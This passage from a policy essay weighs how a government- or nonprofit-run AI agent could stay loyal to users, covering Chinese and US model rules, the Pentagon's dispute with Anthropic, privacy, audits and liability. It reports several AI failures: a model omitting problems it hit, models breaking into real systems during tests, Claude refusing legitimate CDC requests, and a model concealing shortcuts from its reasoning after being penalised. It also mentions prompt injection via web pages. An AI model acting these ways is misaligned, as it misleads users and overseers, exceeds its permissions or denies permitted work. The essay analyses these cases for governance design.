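China also controls models directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard, which became national in November 2025, sets out how to test for this. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also needs at least 500 that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A company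 therefore can't comply by making its model avoid politics altogether.

The United States has taken a milder approach that covers only what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms that let an agency drop a supplier that refuses to correct violations. Under the memo, agencies may apply stricter checks to models that serve the public, and are expected to have similar documentation for models they build themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

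The order remains in force. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft federal AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) takes a calmer view of the memo, comparing it to how the government usually treats high-risk contracts.

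It is fair to demand neutrality from an official agent, but the danger is that the government of the day decides what counts as ideology. For example, a woman might ask a public agent whether her employer passed her over because of her race. A government that regarded advice about discrimination as dogma could use the same contract terms to make the answer less helpful.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

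A government can also pressure a supplier by means outside their contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

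Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

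The government has a serious argument, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, against a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. Voters can remove ministers but not Anthropic's managers, and a supplier with a veto over a public agent could restrict what the agent does for users. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

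Still, the dispute suggests that a supplier's terms would protect users only weakly. Suppose a ministry wanted its agent to report people whose questions hinted at benefit fraud, and the supplier's terms forbade this. The supplier would know that it could lose all its government business by refusing. The ministry might not even need to threaten that, because its contract could override the supplier's terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the federal clause for chatbots and agents, in force since 19 October, generally takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service.

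The Pentagon was not trying to change the answers that the public gets, so the case is evidence of the government's leverage but not of how a welfare ministry would use it. Although the dispute was about weapons, a public agent built on Claude would have had to find and test another model within the government's phase-out period of about six months.

### Flaws that come with the model

A public agent built on a commercial model would also inherit its flaws. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the model was more likely than its predecessor to fail to mention problems it ran into, such as a missing file. An agent with this flaw might submit a disability claim without a doctor's letter it couldn't find, then tell the user that everything went smoothly. OpenAI substantially reduced the problem in its coding agent by adding instructions, and a public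 operator could do the same if it knew about the flaw.

Anthropic reported in September that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they weren't. Anthropic judged this reckless. A benefits agent would work under very different conditions, but it too could do damage by going ahead with a payment when something looked wrong.

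Researchers can reduce some flaws in an open model without its developer's help. In August, AI agents working for Anthropic's researchers reduced ten measurable failures, including flattery, in small open models. A public body could try similar methods, though small models may not be good enough to run an agent.

Commercial agents share these flaws, but if most of the country uses one public agent, a single mistake reaches far more people. Suppose it has 20 million users and a 5 percent chance each year of misreading a new rule in a way that harms 2 percent of them. It would harm an average of 20,000 people a year, but each mistake would harm 400,000, nearly as many as Robodebt affected. With four equally popular agents that make mistakes independently, the average would stay at 20,000. At least one would make the mistake in about 18.5 percent of years, but each mistake would harm 100,000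 people, and the chance of all four making it in the same year would be one in 160,000. Users who compared the agents' answers might also discover a mistake sooner.

That benefit disappears if all four agents rent the same model. A single operator has the advantage of being able to correct everyone at once, but only if it has kept a record of whom it advised.

### One agent with tax, health and welfare records

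A public agent would be most useful if it could read a person's tax, health and welfare records together. The questions people ask it may be even more sensitive than the records. Someone who asks whether she has to declare £300 in cash from babysitting has revealed income that the tax office may not know about. If she suspects the tax office can read the conversation, she will ask a commercial agent or nobody instead.

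The obvious safeguard is to separate the agent from enforcement bodies, but an official promise is not enough to guarantee that separation. Singapore's government promised users of its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, that it would use their data only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister disclosed that the police could obtain the data under their ordinary powers, and they had already done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

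A statute is stronger, but a later government may interpret its exceptions broadly. American law makes tax information confidential, and the tax agency had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities, and by August the tax agency had handed over about 47,000. A federal judge halted the sharing in November, but immigration officials already had the addresses.

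An agent could fetch each record only when a task required it and delete conversations by default, so that its operator would have less data to hand over. Estonia keeps government records in separate databases that exchange data on request, and for many of their records, people can check online which bodies have looked at them. These measures wouldn't help if a criminal or hidden instructions on a web page took control of the agent while it had access to the user's accounts.

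Deleting records also makes it harder to prove that the agent gave bad advice. One compromise would be to encrypt the log with a key that only the user holds. She could decrypt it as evidence in a dispute, but officials could not search everyone's logs for undeclared babysitting income.

### What public broadcasters show about independence

Public broadcasters have tried for decades to take government money without government control. Poland shows how quickly a legislature can end such an arrangement. A law passed around the end of 2015 let the treasury minister choose the heads of public television and radio, and public television's news soon openly favoured the governing party. After the 2023 election, a new government used its powers as owner to replace the management, because the previous government's allies controlled the body that was supposed to make appointments.

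In the United States, Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting as a private nonprofit and usually set aside its money two years ahead, so that its funding wouldn't depend on each year's budget. In July 2025 Congress took back the $1.1 billion it had set aside for the next two years, and the corporation closed.

German broadcasters have stronger protection. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on a broadcaster's supervisory bodies. An independent commission works out how much money the broadcasters need, and the state parliaments can depart from its figure only for limited reasons. After Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase in the monthly fee from €17.50 to €18.36, the court imposed it in 2021. Even so, the states did not approve the next increase, for 2025, on time.

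The German arrangement has worked better because a court can enforce it against the legislature. Few countries have a constitutional rule that would cover an AI agent, so in most of them a new legislative majority could remove the board's protections. A levy on commercial agents could at least fund the public agent outside the annual budget. However, if the levy rose with their sales, the public agent would receive more money as its rivals grew.

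Bias in a public agent would also be harder to notice than bias in a broadcaster. Millions of people see the same news programme, and journalists at other channels readily criticise it, but an agent answers each user privately. If a new instruction discouraged one in ten users from appealing, people outside the operator might never find out.

### Checking the agent from outside

Publishing the agent's instructions would expose crude interference. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims about violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing them. The Office of Management and Budget's memo already lets agencies ask suppliers for such instructions and for any changes resellers make to a model. The same requests could uncover an instruction to favour a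 sponsor. But the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues shows that training can bias a model's answers without any instruction.

A public body could keep using a model with open weights even if the developer fell out with the government. Outsiders would need more than open weights to look for propaganda in the training data, as Waight and colleagues did. They would need what the new federal clause calls a fully open model, whose training data and code are also public. But openness doesn't make a model neutral. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, usually lets anyone download its models, and its V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of the nine current models Messing compared, in both Chinese and English.

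Auditors could test whether the agent stays loyal to users in disputes with the state much as they would test for steering. They could present the same unfair decision as either a ministry's or a private insurer's and check whether the agent suggests an appeal equally often. They should report to parliament, since the ministry would be judging its own agent. They also shouldn't rely too heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Google reported in October that it had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention then rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A ministry that trained its agent not to write embarrassing reasoning could similarly teach it to hide that reasoning.

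If there were several operators, users could switch when one agent became biased. South Korea's three services may give users that choice, but all three depend on one ministry, which could put pressure on them all, so operators with different funders would be safer.

### Who pays for wrong advice

Users need compensation when these checks fail, and the law may entitle them to less from a government than from a company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

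Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy, asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date answer, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments, worth about $4,000. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that bad advice from officials could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. Official chatbots can also give badly wrong answers, as New York's MyCity did, and under the Court's rule someone who lost a pension because of a federal AI agent might have no claim to it.

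A legislature could require the government to honour its agent's advice whenever the user had given the agent accurate facts. The operator might respond by making the agent refuse hard questions, which are often the ones people most need answered. A compensation fund with a limit on each claim would reduce that temptation, but it would not fully compensate the people with the largest losses.

### Would a nonprofit be more loyal?

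A nonprofit neither collects taxes nor pays benefits, so it has no stake in whether a user appeals. Its main weakness is funding. Google pays Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, to make Google the browser's default search engine. A Mozilla executive's 2025 testimony implies that Google provides a little over three-quarters of the organisation's revenue. Mozilla often criticises Google, and users can easily switch to another search engine. Yet when the US government asked a court to ban such payments, Mozilla opposed the ban because losing them could put Firefox out of business.

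Government grants would bring back some of the state's influence. In 2018 The Times reported that charities and companies running British employment programmes had signed contracts that barred them from damaging the work and pensions secretary's reputation. The Department for Work and Pensions denied that the contracts stopped anyone from criticising it. A nonprofit agent helping people appeal against the department's decisions would need a contract without such a clause, or other funding.

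| Safeguard | If the state runs the agent | If a nonprofit runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board and funding | A law can guarantee both, but a later law can remove them | Ministers don't choose the board, but one large donor may be able to close the service |
| Published instructions | Freedom-of-information law may require publication | Publication is voluntary unless a funder or regulator insists |
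| Wall between the agent and enforcement | The same government is on both sides of the wall | The organisation is separate, but courts can still order it to hand over records |
| Several operators | The state can afford several but may control them all | Donors may struggle to support more than one good agent |
| Open models | The state can pay to train one | The nonprofit will probably have to use someone else's |
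| Outside audits | A national auditor often has legal powers to see inside | An auditor may need the nonprofit's permission |
| Redress | Legal immunity may block a claim, but the state can afford to pay | Ordinary law usually applies, but the nonprofit may run out of money |

A state-run agent and an independent nonprofit's agent could share the work. The state-run agent could fill in forms and compare broadband plans, where the government gains little from bad advice. When a user wanted to challenge an official decision, the state-run agent would have to offer to pass the case to the nonprofit's agent, along with any documents the user chose to share. The government could fund the nonprofit under a contract that lasted longer than one parliament and did not depend on how many appeals the nonprofit discouraged or won. Britain's cuts to legal aid suggest that a future government would be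 tempted to end that contract first.
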